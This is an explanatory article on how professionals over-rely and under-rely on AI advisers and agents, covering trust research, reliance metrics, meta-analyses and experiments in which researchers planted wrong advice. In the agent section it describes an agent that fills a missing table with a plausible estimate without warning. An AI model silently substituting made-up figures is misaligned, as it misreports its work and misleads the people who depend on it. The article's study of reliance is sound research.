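# Over-reliance and under-reliance on AI agents in professional work

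## What it means to trust an AI system too much or too little

Over-reliance on AI at work means accepting output that is wrong, while under-reliance means rejecting, ignoring or redoing output that is right. Engineers and psychologists first studied these mistakes in cockpits and control rooms, decades before today's AI systems existed, and much of the vocabulary still comes from that research.

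The same person can trust an AI system too much and too little in one day. Suppose an analyst in London is advising on the purchase of a Polish distributor. In the morning she asks an AI system for a summary of the Polish market. The summary reads well, but its growth figure is five years out of date, and she copies the figure into her memo. After lunch she asks the same system whether the sale would affect the lease on the company's warehouse. The system correctly answers that the landlord may end the lease if the company changes hands. But she has heard that these systems get contracts wrong, and the clause sounds too drastic to be real, so she leaves it out. Raising or lowering her overall trust in the system would have prevented only one of these mistakes.

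### Trust, reliance and reliability

Most researchers in this field define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will perform well, and measure it by asking people. Reliance is behaviour, what a person does with the system's output, and researchers measure it by observing people. The system's reliability is how often it is right on the task in hand, and it does not depend on either trust or reliance. Trust is miscalibrated when people expect the system to be more or less reliable than it is.

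The distinction between attitude and behaviour comes mostly from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*, which treats trust as an attitude within a sequence taken from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

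People also sometimes rely on a tool they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because they had nobody else to ask at two in the morning. Interviews like these show that this happens, but not how common it is.

In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), undergraduates discussed five reasoning questions with an AI adviser and learned the correct answer after each one. For one group, the adviser argued for the wrong answer on the first four questions. On the fifth, where it always disagreed with the student, 61 per cent of this group still switched to its answer, compared with the roughly 40 per cent the researchers estimated would switch by chance. Yet these students afterwards rated their likelihood of following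 such an adviser in real life at only 2.5 out of 7. The fifth question was one on which each student felt especially unsure, which probably raised the switching rate. In a later experiment, the researchers chose questions that participants had answered correctly and with confidence, and an adviser with the same record of wrong answers persuaded only 21 per cent. Distrust does seem to restrain people when they already have an answer they are confident in.

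Surveys of trust are weak evidence of how much people rely on an AI system, and no evidence of whether that reliance is deserved. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors and tracked what they did next. Their reliance fell by less than their stated trust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) also describes people who say they trust a system but don't use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the stakes look high.

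### The four outcomes

To judge reliance, an observer has to know whether the output was right. Crossing that with what the person did gives four cases.

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects, ignores or redoes it |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance (the lease clause) |
| **The output is wrong** | Over-reliance (the growth figure) | Correct rejection |

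Both mistakes appear in the transcripts that Jones and colleagues published. One participant kept a wrong answer after the adviser had explained the right one. Another received good advice for four rounds, then let the adviser talk them out of a correct answer.

Appropriate reliance means telling right output from wrong in each case and acting on the difference. If a system is right 90 times in 100, a user who accepts everything gets 90 correct answers, which may be better than they could do alone, but they have over-relied ten times and never distinguished right output from wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes this point against studies that count agreement with the AI as a success. Agreement can also be mistaken for reliance when a person already had the right answer before the system gave it. Researchers have proposed several competing formulas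 to deal with this problem.

Over-reliance is also easier to detect than under-reliance. A wrong growth figure that someone accepted may embarrass the firm later. When someone discards correct output and redoes the work, the extra hours are almost the only trace, so an organisation that counts only errors in finished work will miss most under-reliance.

Two tendencies can lead to these mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion, a term associated with experiments published in 2015, is the tendency to reject advice from a machine that the same person would accept from a human. People can also make these mistakes for other reasons. The analyst, for example, might have dropped the lease clause because she was in a hurry.

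### Where the ideas came from

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a process because the machine controls it better than the operator does, and then ask the operator to make sure the machine is controlling it properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can check its decisions as they happen, so she concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task". Laboratory studies had also shown that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

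Her paper also describes the opposite failure, trusting automation too little. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also cites a study in which computer assistance made results worse because the operator still made every decision and had to check the computer as well.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two failures misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation, and they traced much of it to false alarms, which are frequent when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. If a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in one per cent of normal hours, it will sound about eleven times in a thousand hours,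 and ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will be right ten times out of eleven but will miss the real fault. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on human performance. In their account, abuse can produce both misuse and disuse, so a worker's over-reliance or under-reliance may result from a decision made by a designer or manager.

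Lee and See then connected both failures to trust. In one of their cases, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In another, paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Trust that exceeds a system's capability can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it can lead to disuse. Calibration is how closely trust matches capability. Lee and See added that trust should have resolution, meaning that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust, and specificity, meaning that trust applies to a particular function at a particular moment rather than to the whole machine.

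A user can have perfectly calibrated trust in a system and still not know whether a particular answer is right. If a system reads nine leases in ten correctly, a user who expects exactly that still does not know which lease it will misread. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues with confidently held answers, some participants had an adviser that was right four times running. When it then argued against an answer they had correct, 67 per cent gave up the answer, misled by a sensible inference from the adviser's record.

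### What is different about knowledge work

Fike and colleagues point out that most of the older theory developed around structured tasks with fairly stable feedback. The operator in a paper mill can look at the paper to see whether something has gone wrong, but an analyst, a lawyer or a policy adviser receives prose, which shows few outward signs of error. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but an outdated number in a well-written paragraph is easy to miss. According to *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), financial advice can seem clear, relevant and credible while leaving out the uncertainty. The usual marks of good scholarship don't offer much protection either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experimental work in which citations raised readers' trust even when the support behind them was weak.

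People also often lack feedback on the advice these systems give. Jones and colleagues note that people mostly consult them about matters they do not already know, which makes errors hard to spot. The outcome of financial or career advice may take years to arrive. When a business decision fails, the advice is only one cause among many, and some questions, such as historical or political ones, never get a decisive answer. When the researchers withheld the correct answers from participants, the conversations alone did not teach them which adviser to believe. An adviser with a perfect record persuaded 38 per cent of participants on the last question, and one that had been wrong every time persuaded 48 per cent, a difference within the range of chance.

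Accuracy is also uneven. Jones and colleagues describe the performance of language models, the systems behind most current AI assistants, as often inconsistent and unpredictable. This creates a hard problem of specificity, in Lee and See's sense, because the line between what a model does well and what it does badly may not match the way a professional divides up tasks. Two leases in the same pile may look like the same job, even if one depends on a term defined forty pages earlier. A user who has watched the system handle the simpler lease has learned less than she thinks about how it will handle the other.

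Despite the volume of research, it is still uncertain how much professionals differ from other people in how they rely on AI. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and 20 of them used novices. Experts have more knowledge to help them catch errors, but they may also be more confident, which could lead them to dismiss correct answers.

### From adviser to agent

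So far the system has been an AI adviser, which recommends an answer and leaves the decision to the person. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine, a spreadsheet or a company's files, and returns finished work. The analyst who once asked two questions can now ask for the whole memo. The agent searches for market data, opens the lease, converts the currencies and writes the text, and she receives twelve pages with forty figures. She doesn't see that the agent took the growth rate from an old table.

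Accepting or rejecting such a memo now involves a separate choice about each figure. If one figure is wrong, she over-relies on it by signing off the whole memo, and under-relies on the other thirty-nine if she distrusts the memo and rewrites it from scratch. Lee and See had already warned that reliance is often a matter of degree and that treating it as on or off was a simplification, which is a bigger problem with agents.

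Several of Bainbridge's observations carry over with little change, and the blog essay *AI and the ironies of automation* explicitly applies them to office work done by agents under a human monitor. Bainbridge argued that if a person is to check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even where that is technically inefficient. Otherwise, someone who disagrees with the result cannot trace where the disagreement starts. She also noted that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled. Similarly, an agent that finds a table missing and fills the gap with a plausible estimate creates a silent defect, an error that raises no warning and passes whatever checks the user has in place. Plant operators who ran a process by hand also built up a mental picture of its current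 state. An analyst who receives a memo instead of writing it lacks the equivalent knowledge, such as which numbers to be uneasy about.

The analogy has a limit, though. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible partly because the plant kept running while the operator checked it. An analyst reviewing a memo can stop, open the sources and recompute the figures, so the difficulty in most knowledge work is that thorough checking may take as much time as the agent saved.

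### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for how people depend on AI. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance on another person can only be disappointed (as recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this distinction to AI. According to Ryan, trusting someone means having confidence in them, believing them competent, being vulnerable to their actions, being open to betrayal by them, and supposing that they act from goodwill or a sense of obligation. AI can meet the first three conditions, but it has no goodwill and nobody can hold it responsible, so people rely on it rather than trust it. Ryan was responding to a European Commission expert group that wanted people to trust AI, and he argued that such talk draws responsibility away from those who develop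 and use the systems.

One reply is that people treat these systems as trustees regardless of what philosophers conclude. Everett and colleagues grant that the objection may be correct but point out that it leaves the psychological question open. They cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". Mark Coeckelbergh had earlier proposed the term "quasi trust" for such attitudes, but Ryan argues that quasi trust is just misplaced trust. *Keep Trusting* treats trust in AI as a distinct notion that shares a conceptual core with trust between people.

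Ryan's objection to the word "trust" makes little difference to counting over-reliance and under-reliance. He calls trust in the sense of expected performance the rational account, and he would label it "reliance", a word that means behaviour in most of the empirical literature. The objection matters more when something has gone wrong and people ask why. Jones and colleagues asked the students whose adviser was always wrong whether it had made mistakes or had instructions to mislead them. On a seven-point scale, the students rated the two explanations almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9. The researchers had in fact told the model to argue for wrong answers, so the intention behind the bad advice was theirs.

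## How over-reliance and under-reliance are measured

Most experimenters have participants answer a question alone, see the advice, and then keep or change their answer, to separate reliance on the advice from mere agreement with it. Psychologists developed this design, which they call the judge-advisor system, to study how people take advice from one another. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis use it or a version with more steps.

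When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first answer and the advice that the person travels:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

Suppose the analyst guesses that the Polish market is growing at 4 per cent a year, the AI adviser estimates 8 per cent, and she settles on 5. She has moved one of the four points between her guess and the advice, so the weight is 0.25. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it fully. If the advice equals her first answer, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined.

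Weight of advice does not depend on whether the advice was accurate. The analyst's score is 0.25 whether the market is really growing at 8 per cent, in which case she changed her estimate too little, or at 4 per cent, in which case she should not have changed it at all.

### Two ratios

With answers that are simply right or wrong, there are eight possible sequences of first answer, advice and final answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, set aside the four in which the person and the adviser agreed from the start, since nobody can say which of the two the person was relying on. From the other four they build two ratios:

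relative AI reliance = correct switches ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = correct refusals ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

Under-reliance is the amount by which relative AI reliance falls short of 100 per cent, and over-reliance is the amount by which relative self-reliance does. Both measures can be low at once, which a single score for "amount of reliance" would not show.

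Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios with 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants received advice from a text classifier that is normally right 86 per cent of the time, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Among participants who saw the advice without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6 per cent and relative self-reliance was 71.9 per cent. The researchers concluded that these participants under-relied on the advice a lot but were good at resisting it when it was wrong.

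The second half of that reading looks too generous. Participants held firm against wrong advice 71.9 per cent of the time, so they gave in to it 28.1 per cent of the time, almost as often as they gave in to right advice (29.6 per cent). They seldom changed their minds, and they hardly told right advice from wrong. This is unsurprising, since on their own they classified only about 55 per cent of the reviews correctly, and guessing would have got them 50. Adding the two ratios gives a quick test. Someone who switches at random, whether often or rarely, will on average have ratios that add up to 100 per cent, so only a total above 100 is a sign that someone can tell right advice from wrong.

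Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering first can also change how people use the AI's advice. A person who has already committed to an answer may cling to it, or may be better prepared to judge the advice, so this design can lower over-reliance and raise under-reliance compared with ordinary use. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) add in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real decisions include no independent first answer. This is plainly true of work done by agents, since people don't write a full memo themselves before reading the agent's version. Schemmer and colleagues suggest having other people do the tasks without AI and using their answers to estimate what the first answer would have been, though this only approximates how any one person would have answered.

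### One hundred leases

To see what the ratios measure, suppose the analyst has to decide, for each of 100 leases, whether the landlord may end it if the company changes hands. She answers yes or no, sees the AI adviser's answer, and answers again.

| Before the second answer | Leases | What she then does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
| Only the advice is right | 30 | Switches in 18, refuses in 12 | 18 |
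| Only she is right | 10 | Switches in 6, holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Neither is right | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **72** |

She would have scored 60 alone, and the adviser would have scored 80. Her relative AI reliance is 18 out of 30, or 60 per cent, and her relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40 per cent. Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would score 90. They would still get the last ten leases wrong, because she and the adviser were both wrong on those and, on a yes/no question, that means they gave the same answer.

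The analyst over-relies 6 times, by giving up a right answer, and under-relies 12 times, by refusing one. If she followed the adviser in every disagreement, she would gain the 12 leases she had wrongly refused, lose the 4 on which she had rightly held firm, and finish on 80, the adviser's own score. Relying on it more everywhere can't take her past 80, and relying on it less everywhere takes her back towards 60. Her two ratios add up to 100 per cent, which means that she follows the adviser in 60 per cent of disagreements whether it is right or wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that when people cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, their expected accuracy never exceeds the AI's.

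The example also shows how much a published rate of over-reliance depends on what the researchers divided by. The analyst ends up accepting 16 of the adviser's 20 wrong answers, or 80 per cent, if the count includes the ten leases on which she had made the same mistake herself. Schemmer and colleagues would leave those ten out, because the advice did not cause the error, and would count 6 out of 10. Under-reliance is 12 out of the 80 right answers on the broader count, and 12 out of 30 on the narrower one. Raees and Papangelis found the field evenly divided, with ten studies using the broader approach and ten using the two ratios. (The remaining two ask whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm.)

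Studies can also use the same name for different measures. *Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, used the answer-twice design with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings and reported "appropriate reliance" of 28 per cent. Its formula adds up correct switches, correct refusals and any right answers reached after both the doctor and the AI were wrong, then divides by all cases. Cases where the two agreed count only if the doctor's confidence rose when both were right or fell when both were wrong. With the same decisions, the analyst would score 22 per cent if her confidence never changed and 82 per cent if it always changed in the right direction. Someone who always chose correctly when their answer and the AI's differed, but whose confidence never changed, would score 40 per cent. The doctors' 28 per cent is therefore less poor than it sounds, and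 it is not comparable with the analyst's 60 and 40.

### Why agreement and trust scores are poor substitutes

Many researchers report simpler numbers. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two of them. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. Raees and Papangelis found each measure in eight of their 22 studies and object that neither accounts for whether the advice was right.

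The analyst's agreement fraction is 84 per cent, because she matches the adviser on the 60 leases where they agreed from the start and on the 24 where she switched. But those switches could have fallen anywhere among the 40 disagreements. She would have scored 84 if she had made them all where the advice was right, but 64 if she had made ten of them where only her first answer was right. Schoeffer and colleagues give a starker example, in which a system is right 7 times out of 10 and a person accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations. The person's accuracy can range from 40 to 100 per cent, and a person who accepted recommendations at random would average 58.

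Overall accuracy, which 16 of the 22 studies report, is a better measure because it depends on whether answers are correct. It can still rise just because people follow the AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent), and the researchers could not detect a difference between the effects of explanations on right and wrong advice. They warn against reading the higher score as better discrimination. The analyst's score would similarly rise from 72 to 76 if she followed the adviser in 80 per cent of disagreements instead of 60, even though she would be no better at spotting a bad answer.

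Trust questionnaires measure over-reliance and under-reliance even less directly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425). The ratings accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they did so. A gap between stated trust and behaviour also appears in workplaces.

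In the hotel-review experiment, participants with more trust had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, so they made fewer under-reliance errors and more over-reliance errors. A high trust score alone therefore does not show whether someone relies on AI appropriately. The questionnaire also missed a change that the behavioural measure detected. When Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words that had influenced the classifier, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent (a difference on the edge of statistical significance), while average trust stayed at about 4.4 out of 7. Raees and Papangelis add that people may express high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them.

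Of the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, thirteen report over-reliance as a separate measure and only eight report under-reliance. Nearly all of this work uses questions with a fixed right answer, and a person accepts or rejects the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that generative AI output often has no single correct version, and that researchers have barely begun to work out how to measure reliance on it.

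### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

The analyst finished 18 points short of perfect choice. She might have followed the adviser at the wrong rate, or she might have followed it at a sensible rate but on the wrong leases, and the remedies would differ. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two by comparing the real person with an imaginary rational one who sees the same case and the same pair of answers, and has to pick one answer. Their framework needs five quantities:

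- B is the real person's score, here 72.
- R∅ is the baseline, the score from always going with whichever party is better on average, here 80.
- R is the benchmark, the rational person's expected score when choosing case by case, here 90.
- Rm is the expected score of a rational person who has to follow the AI at the same rate as the real one, but follows it in the best possible cases.
- Δ is R − R∅, the most that combining the two parties can add, here 10.

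The rate in question is the share of disagreements in which the person takes the AI's answer. For the analyst it is 24 out of 40. A rational person with 24 switches to make would use all of them on the 30 leases where only the advice is right. She would stand her ground on the remaining 16, which include all ten where only she is right, so Rm is 50 + 24 + 10 = 84. The losses are then:

reliance loss = (R − Rm) ÷ Δ = (90 − 84) ÷ 10 = 0.6

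discrimination loss = (Rm − B) ÷ Δ = (84 − 72) ÷ 10 = 1.2

So the analyst loses 6 points by following at the wrong rate and 12 by choosing the wrong leases. Dividing each loss by Δ expresses it as a share of what collaboration could have added, which lets researchers compare experiments on different tasks. Her losses total 1.8 on this scale. Any total above 1 means the person would have done better by always following the stronger party.

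Guo and colleagues use "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" only for the rate at which a person follows the adviser when the two disagree. A perfect chooser would follow the adviser in 30 of the 40 disagreements, or 75 per cent. The analyst follows it in 60 per cent, so by Guo and colleagues' definition she under-relies. Schemmer and colleagues, who look at single decisions, would say she both over-relies and under-relies. The two descriptions are compatible, but readers have to check which sense of "under-reliance" the researchers mean.

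All this assumes that something in the leases or the two answers always shows who is right. If nothing does, and the adviser's mistakes are scattered at random, the best policy in a disagreement is to side with whoever is right more often. That is the adviser, who is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so the benchmark R falls from 90 to 80. Anyone who follows the adviser in 60 per cent of disagreements without useful cues can expect to score 72, which is what the analyst got. She is now 8 points short of the benchmark, entirely because of her rate of following, and has no discrimination loss. (Δ is also zero, so the normalised losses can no longer be calculated.) The same 100 decisions can therefore support opposite diagnoses, depending on whether she had information that showed who was right.

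Real tasks presumably lie in between, so Guo and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for the benchmark. For the upper bound, they treat the experiment's data as the whole truth, which overstates how well a rational person could do because that person in effect knows the outcome of each case. For the lower bound, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group, and test it on held-out data.

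They then re-analysed three well-known experiments, mostly using the upper bound. In a hotel-review study by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even perfect use of the human answers would hardly have improved on it, so the experiment can't reveal much about whether people and AI complement each other. Bansal and colleagues had used questions from a law-school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. They suspected that explanations failed to help because participants over-relied on the AI. Participants did follow the AI more often than they should have, but this caused very little of their loss in performance. Nearly all of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Such people would gain more from cues about which answers to doubt than from general advice to be more sceptical.

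In the remaining experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction straight away. This is some evidence that the answer-twice design changes the behaviour researchers use it to measure.

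### When checking is worth the trouble

In these experiments the person already has two answers and picks one. A professional with a finished piece of work from an agent usually has only the agent's version, and has to decide whether to spend time checking it. Let p be the chance that the output is right, L the loss if an error gets through, d the share of errors that a check would catch, and c the cost of the check. Accepting the output unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Checking costs c for certain, and some errors still slip past, so its expected cost is c + (1 − d)(1 − p)L. Checking is the cheaper option when

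d(1 − p)L > c

Suppose the analyst needs ten minutes, worth £15, to trace a figure in the memo back to its source. The agent gets 98 per cent of such figures right, and her check would catch 80 per cent of the errors. If a wrong figure would mean £500 of rework, the check saves an average of 0.8 × 0.02 × £500, or £8. That is less than the £15 it costs, so she should skip it. If the figure sets the price of the whole purchase and an error would cost £50,000, the check saves an average of £800, and she should do it.

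Accepting some output unchecked is therefore rational. Over a thousand of the £500 figures, the analyst who never checks will let 20 errors through, and each is a case of over-reliance in the sense of accepting wrong output. But checking everything would cost £15,000 and save £8,000, so the errors don't prove that she was careless. Guo and colleagues cite a distinction by Fok and Weld that applies here, between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it, given what the person could expect at the time.

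There is some sign that people weigh the value of a correct answer against the effort of getting it. According to Raees and Papangelis, people are less inclined to over-rely when that value is high relative to the effort. They contrast an email to one's boss, where an unprofessional tone could do harm, with judging the mood of a tweet. The stakes in experiments can be very low. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct classification, and half of the advice was wrong, so even an infallible check would have earned a participant only about 6 cents per review. People who don't check advice for 6 cents may well check a contract, so results from such experiments may not carry over to professional work.

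However, the condition is easy to misuse because it requires the chance that this particular output is right, and a user with miscalibrated trust will put in the wrong number. If the agent were right about only 95 per cent of the figures, a check on a £500 figure would be worth £20 and the analyst should make it, but she would not if she still believed the rate was 98 per cent. The value of d also varies with the kind of error. For a silent defect it is close to zero by definition, so repeating the usual check would waste money however high the stakes, and she needs a different check. The condition also leaves out the chance that a check leads her to reject a correct output, and it treats c and L as falling on the same party. An employee who has to check in her own evening, while the firm would bear the loss from an error, may skip checks that the firm would have paid for.

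### People, AI and both together

The analyst with her 100 leases did better than she would have alone, but worse than the adviser would have alone. Experiments have found the same pattern on average. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, from −0.39 to −0.07).

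The results depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one of the experiments, people sorting pictures of birds scored 81 per cent, the AI 73, and people with the AI 90. In the same experiment, people detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent, the AI 73, and the combination 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. That judgement would then be a by-product of expertise, though their data can't confirm this.

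Results for combinations also varied by type of task, with losses when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and gains when they created something such as a text or an image (g = 0.19, though this comes from only 34 effects and could be due to chance). Around 85 per cent of the effects came from choices among fixed options, and in more than 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The meta-analysis is therefore mainly about AI advisers, most of them older than today's generative systems, and has little bearing on agents. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, the last years covered, showed no overall effect in either direction, unlike the full set. Other researchers have since re-analysed the experiments to see whether feedback made a difference.

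Newer evidence suggests that the deficit has not disappeared with better systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The intervals for the old and new deficits overlap, so there is no good evidence that the deficit has grown.

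Only 171 of the 1,955 effects come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and these provide all the evidence about the deficit. The other experiments compared people who had AI with people who did not, which can show that AI helps but not whether the person still adds anything. Since the researchers included only peer-reviewed papers, the systems in the data are probably well behind those now in use. If AI now outperforms people on more tasks, more tasks will be the kind where combinations did worse than the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is promising, though only three of the earlier experiments had tried this. The comparison is exploratory, since those experiments may differ from the others in other ways.

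Although the average is negative, people sometimes improve on a good system's performance. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5 per cent of questions correctly, and people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved on their own performance even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. The researchers attribute this to active questioning and error-checking. In the lease example, gains like these would come from the ten leases that neither the analyst nor the adviser read correctly. Schemmer and colleagues leave these leases out of their ratios, and Guo and colleagues' rational chooser could never get them right because it can only pick one of the two answers.

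## Experiments in which people follow wrong advice

A good AI adviser makes so few mistakes that a short experiment won't catch many of them. To study how people handle wrong advice, researchers therefore plant errors or choose tasks on which they know the system fails. In both kinds of experiment, people follow much of the wrong advice, including doctors and management consultants. How to interpret the results depends on whom the researchers compared the misled group with.

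### Wrong advice against right advice, and against none

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, which ran from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside the usual reference sources. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The other 22 got unaltered recommendations. About 70 per cent of each group chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

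Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each, choosing the most likely one, and sensible next steps. Doctors with flawed recommendations averaged 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for those with error-free ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.3 to 19.7. For choosing the most likely diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

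These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors averaged about 28 points.

Both groups of doctors had the same model, training and cases, so the difference between the groups comes from the errors in the advice, not from the distraction of having a chatbot or the time spent reading its output. A comparison with doctors who had no AI would have mixed these effects together. But without such a group, the trial can't show that flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. Some doctors in the control group presumably got a diagnosis right only because ChatGPT supplied it. If a doctor in the other group missed the same diagnosis and would have missed it alone, that miss widens the gap between the groups even though the bad advice didn't cause it.

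The trial also had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to wrong advice, but not whether the training helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has since tested a remedy on 72 doctors trained in AI.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to prompt it. The researchers designed one task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants had to use financial data and interview notes to write a memo telling a chief executive which of the company's three brands to invest in. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed a crucial point in the notes.

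Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that 84.5 per cent of the consultants without AI recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those with GPT-4 and a brief overview of prompting. On average, the consultants with AI did worse by 19 percentage points, and the overview did not visibly help.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that the consultants with GPT-4 also finished 18 to 30 per cent faster. Somers, in *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers’ productivity*, reports that the consultants' written justifications improved even when the recommendation was wrong. The chief executive in the exercise would have received more bad recommendations, with better arguments for them.

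Dell'Acqua told Somers that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". The consultants may have done so, but it is hard to tell from a memo and a completion time whether someone stopped thinking or considered GPT-4's argument and found it convincing.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the main laboratory experiment, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

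In an experiment by Shaw and Nave, people working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with a chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

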